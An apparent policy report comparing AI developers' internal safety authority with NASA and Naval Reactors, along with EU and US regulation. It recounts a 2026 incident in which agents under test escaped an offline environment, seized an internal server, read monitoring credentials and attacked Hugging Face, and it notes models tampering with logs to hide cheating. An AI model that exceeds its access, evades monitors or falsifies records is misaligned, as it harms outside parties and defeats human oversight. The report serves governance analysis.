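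In the EU, people who work with AI developers can securely report possible violations through the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The EU's general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy culture is also not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks. A researcher in San Francisco would probably still rely mainly on Californian law if she lost her job. New York's general labour law protects employees in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

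These protections let an employee bypass a manager, but they don't give her authority over the decision. Suppose a tester learns that her colleagues spent two days checking a model's biology skills, when she thinks they needed two weeks. She thinks nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. Under SB 53 she might have nothing to report, unless the company's framework had promised longer tests. If the release needed her approval, she could withhold it until the team had finished testing, and the company would have to convince her or get someone to overrule her.

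A vague framework therefore also weakens protection for staff. Breaking a published framework can violate SB 53, so an xAI employee who saw a model exceed one of the old numerical limits could have reported a specific breach. Since June, the same employee would have to argue that the risk was unacceptable, which is much harder.

### What is in force and who enforces it

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
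|---|---|---|---|
| Internal responsibility | Risk executive separate from research, or a suitable alternative; no veto | Published description | Published description |
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | Due on 1 January 2027 |
| Enforced by | European Commission, through its AI Office | State Attorney General | State Attorney General |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

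The US federal government has no comparable requirement. In August 2026 it was drafting a process for vetting advanced models before release, but participation was voluntary and the White House did not plan to publish the details, according to Fortune (2026).

The European Commission has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, get access to models for testing and require a company to reduce a risk (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

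So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers whose models pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to dozens of companies, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported. In November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of the questions Uuk summarised was about who had approved the tests or releases.

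The same newsletter describes an open letter that urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Its signatories also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies tell it, because the most demanding duties rest on the companies' own declarations. That would take people. The AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor developers when enforcement began, according to Fortune (2026). The campaign group Pour Demain, one of the letter's organisers, has recommended at least 160 for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

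## Do the AI roles match the NASA and Navy models?

The AI roles match the NASA and Navy models only in part. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a technical authority's most useful power, since the chief executive cannot approve a risk assessment alone. At OpenAI, a board committee can probably halt a release, but the safety staff who know the models best can only advise. Neither company has published a rule that would protect someone who refused to approve a launch, and each has had one person responsible for both research and safety.

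NASA and the Navy work from published rules, so the table lists a gap in those rules as "absent". A company may have internal rules that outsiders cannot see, so the table lists a gap in its public policy as "not disclosed".

| Feature | NASA's technical authority | Naval Reactors | Anthropic's RSO | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line clear of programme management | Partly present | Present | Not disclosed | Partly present |
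| Separate funding | Present | Partly present | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Ownership of requirements and waivers | Present | Present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Power to stop work | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Own data and staff | Partly present | Present | Partly present | Partly present |
| Protection of the post | Absent | Present | Not disclosed | Absent |

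OpenAI looks better here than it should because its column combines the powers of the head of preparedness, the SAG and the SSC. The only power that comes with the title of head of preparedness is to propose changes to a policy.

### Who can overrule a refusal

NASA's Administrator can overrule the refusal of a waiver, and OpenAI's leadership can likewise reject the SAG's recommendations. But nobody below OpenAI's leadership can issue a binding refusal. A NASA manager who is refused a waiver must change the part, find better evidence or appeal to a higher level, while an OpenAI research manager who gets an unwelcome recommendation can just hope that the chief executive rejects it.

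Michael Griffin publicly explained why he overruled his Chief Engineer in 2006, but OpenAI's chief executive does not have to answer the SAG in writing. Outsiders also cannot be sure who accepts risks from day to day. According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), staff told the New York Times that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made most of the routine security decisions and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

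Anthropic's policy names nobody who can overrule the RSO, which makes the RSO's veto formally stronger than a NASA engineer's. In practice, the RSO and the chief executive would probably settle a deadlock by seniority, which would favor the chief executive.

The gap is widest between the companies and Naval Reactors, whose director the Navy cannot replace on its own.

### When the judge also runs the work

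Naval Reactors does worse on another test, the separation of safety from design, because its director is in charge of both. Jared Kaplan had a similar dual role at Anthropic, and OpenAI's vice president for research and safety has one now.

This combination is fairly safe in the Navy because the director normally stays for eight years and gains little when a particular ship sails on time. An AI founder who owns shares may gain a good deal when a model launches on time, so the companies concentrate authority as the Navy does but without the same conditions. If they cannot create those conditions, SUBSAFE is a better model because a separate directorate decides on waivers.

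### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a timeline of what its staff saw before its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so readers can ask what a technical authority would have changed. Most of the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI alone. Two people from METR and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, but they focused on the period from 7 to 13 July, after those warnings (METR, 2026). Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

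Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. They added no new protections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried the New York Times' report. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, responded that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns.

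If this account is right, the warning reached top executives unfiltered and they set it aside because of the schedule, so a better reporting line would not have helped. But an office that owned a rule against running models with reduced safeguards and no monitoring could have refused an exception, and the executives would have had to overrule the office. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

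But somebody would have had to write that rule before any test had led to an attack on another company, and to justify the computing power it would use.

The trouble began in Artifactory, a store of software packages that models could use during training and tests. On 12 May an agent (a model working through a task on its own) could not find a file it needed, so it left a note there asking for it. Other agents found the note and added their own, creating a message board. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet without permission. Around that time an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and also noticed some of the forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

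Under a reporting rule like that of Naval Reactors, the team would not have had to decide whether the internet access was serious. The environment was supposed to be offline, so someone would have had to disconnect it or ask for a waiver.

The first notes would still have been easy to miss, since a request for a missing file looks harmless. The office would also have had far more to read than GAO's staff, who could read through a sample of the Navy's incident reports. OpenAI's investigators later searched millions of model runs. Only software can read that much, so the office would have depended on the automated monitors that OpenAI had not applied to these tests.

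On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. They saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other parts of the network, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

A hacking test will set off hacking alarms, so this one may have looked like a sign that the test was working. An independent office could have stopped the run with little disruption, because it was a measurement and no customer was using the model. The people who wanted to continue would then have had to show that the agents were still contained.

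Stopping that run might not have been enough. Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before, and responders did not discover this until 5 July. If the office had stopped the test without looking further, agents in other runs could have kept using that access.

The agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running within hours, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not understand how important the message board was.

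This was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because an independent office would no longer have had to predict anything. It could have refused to restart the tests until someone explained how the agents had taken over an internal server. Investigating that would probably have led back to the signs from May and June.

Even a careful investigation could have missed the flaw that the agents exploited next, which nobody had known about. The office would have needed to insist on live monitoring or complete isolation from the internet, as well as repairs to the known faults. An office responsible for dangerous behaviour by models could also easily have left a broken server to the security department. OpenAI at first understood even the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

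Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, which left a little over three days to stop them. A board that meets weekly, as the NESC's did, could have missed that whole period, so only an automatic alarm and someone with standing permission to act would have helped at this stage.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was affected. An office that had collected the signs from May and June might have asked whether OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, after another internal alarm, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in.

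By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The hardware at NASA could not get into the inspectors' files. A technical authority for AI needs records that the models cannot reach, or it may not be able to trust its own data.

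### Would the model work at an AI company?

A technical authority needs requirements to own, and AI has few settled ones. Most of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the attack, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project argued that on a plain reading the models had reached the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune (2026) asked about this. An officer who wants to refuse a release because of such a threshold may first have to win an argument about what the threshold means.

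The Navy also had to write standards for a technology that hardly existed. Hyman Rickover's group had no nuclear submarine to copy, so it worked out its requirements while building one. SUBSAFE produced its first certification rules in about six months, partly because it kept its scope narrow.

An AI developer could begin just as narrowly. It could forbid tests with reduced safeguards unless monitors are running, and forbid a restart after an escape until someone outside the research team agrees. Neither rule requires a theory of how to make AI safe. Developers also have incidents to learn from. In May 2026, according to The Decoder, METR used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 cases in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

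The comparison with the Navy is weaker on evidence, because a weld cannot falsify its own test record, whereas an AI model may try to. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to hide that they had cheated. An authority that relied on those logs would have the same problem as the officers who read USS Hampton's false chemistry records.

A developer can stop work at once and take its time over restarting, as Naval Reactors does with its training reactors, so speed is a less serious objection than it seems. OpenAI's research systems can already halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A fast stop helps only if the person who notices a problem has permission to order it. In August 2026 OpenAI was still planning to clarify who could pause work after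 models misbehaved and approve restarting it.

The objection about competition is harder to answer. Anthropic gave competition as the main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and an officer who blocks a model for six months may let a less careful company take the lead. The Navy had a rival in the Soviet Union, but it did not lose customers when a submarine was delayed.

Many of an authority's refusals would set a company back less than that. Monitoring a test or holding up a restart for a week would rarely decide who wins the race. OpenAI has survived a two-week pause in part of its training and the cancellation of a model. Longer delays would put a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors had to follow similar rules. OpenAI has called for developers to act together, alongside government measures, to keep safety in step with capabilities. On 30 November, its leaders used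 *People must remain in control of the future* to propose a starting point for common standards. Until such standards exist, an internal authority will probably be better at preventing reckless tests than at holding back a finished model for long.

Shares create a problem that NASA and the Navy did not have. A safety officer who owns shares in the company may lose money by withholding approval. The company could pay the officer a salary with no shares or bonuses, much as the Navy's reactor laboratories worked for a fixed fee. That would remove the officer's own conflict of interest, but colleagues whose savings depend on the share price would still have reason to resent a delay.

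The remaining objection is that these posts lack the backing of a public body and a statute, both of which the director of Naval Reactors has. Rickover's post in the Atomic Energy Commission gave him public authority even during the decades he ran the office without such a statute.

OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is a more useful precedent because it gives public officials an interest in who can block decisions inside a private company. The same approach could protect the person who advises the committee.

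### What a closer match would need

AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) that AI developers adopt a scheme common in banking and other industries. Research and product teams are responsible for the risks in their own work, risk specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors tell the board whether the whole arrangement works. The EU Code of Practice divides responsibility in a similar way.

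Schuett argued in a 2023 paper that AI developers need such auditors, who would be independent of senior management and could also receive reports from whistleblowers. At OpenAI, an auditor could have told the board in spring 2026 that the monitors did not cover hacking tests, but could not have stopped the tests, because the proposal gives auditors a reporting line and no veto. Schuett concedes that auditors cost money and add friction, and that little empirical evidence supports their use in this setting. Open opposition to auditors is likely to be mild, because most large developers have already signed the Code.

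In 2023, Koessler and Schuett also reviewed risk assessment methods from other safety-critical industries. One is related to the analysis of NASA's technical authority by Nancy Leveson's group. Someone applying it to OpenAI's tests would determine who must approve a restart and what that person needs to know. The method mainly requires time from people who understand the systems. Doing this work before a large training run makes it possible to change the plan without wasting months of computing. Research managers may object more to acting on the results than to using the method.

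To create something like NASA's technical authority, a developer would have to let a risk specialist veto dangerous tests and restarts as well as releases. Only a board committee should be able to overrule a veto, and it should have to give its reasons in writing. This would cause delays, some of them unnecessary, because the specialist will sometimes be wrong. Requiring the committee to answer within a few days would address most of OpenAI's concern about a "filibuster".

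**Data and staff.** The specialist would need a direct feed from the monitors and enough engineers to investigate what they find. Monitoring takes computing power that researchers want for training, so research managers have a reason to resist it. The executives who answered the two employees' emails put the release date first, which suggests that top executives could resist it too. Many staff might support the change, since researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic accused management in late November 2026 of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which retold an Axios report.

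Protection from dismissal has become more pressing since OpenAI fired three members of its safety team around the start of October. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Korbak said the company had told him, but not in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the investigation.

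Outsiders cannot tell who is right. In a joint letter, the three wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI, and this could be true even if the company had good grounds for them. A rule that only the board can remove the head of safety would not have covered them, so the protection should extend to the head's staff, perhaps as a right to written reasons and an appeal to the board. This would make it harder for the company to dismiss someone who is incompetent or who really does leak secrets.

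Chief executives would presumably oppose the change, and some shareholders might too. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Dario Amodei to tone down his warnings about AI, though another investor found them credible. Investors who dislike warnings are unlikely to welcome an officer who can delay a product and is hard to replace.

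**Outside investigators.** METR wants independent investigations into the root causes of misbehaviour by AI agents. These would establish which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active. Such an investigation of the Hugging Face attack should start with the events of May, which were not the focus of the six-day visit.

The fired employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in November METR and three other outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, began assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and disclosing conflicts of interest. Commercial secrets or dangerous details could leak through such access, so security staff have a legitimate reason to limit it. The assessors can find what managers have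 missed, but someone inside the company must still be able to act on it.
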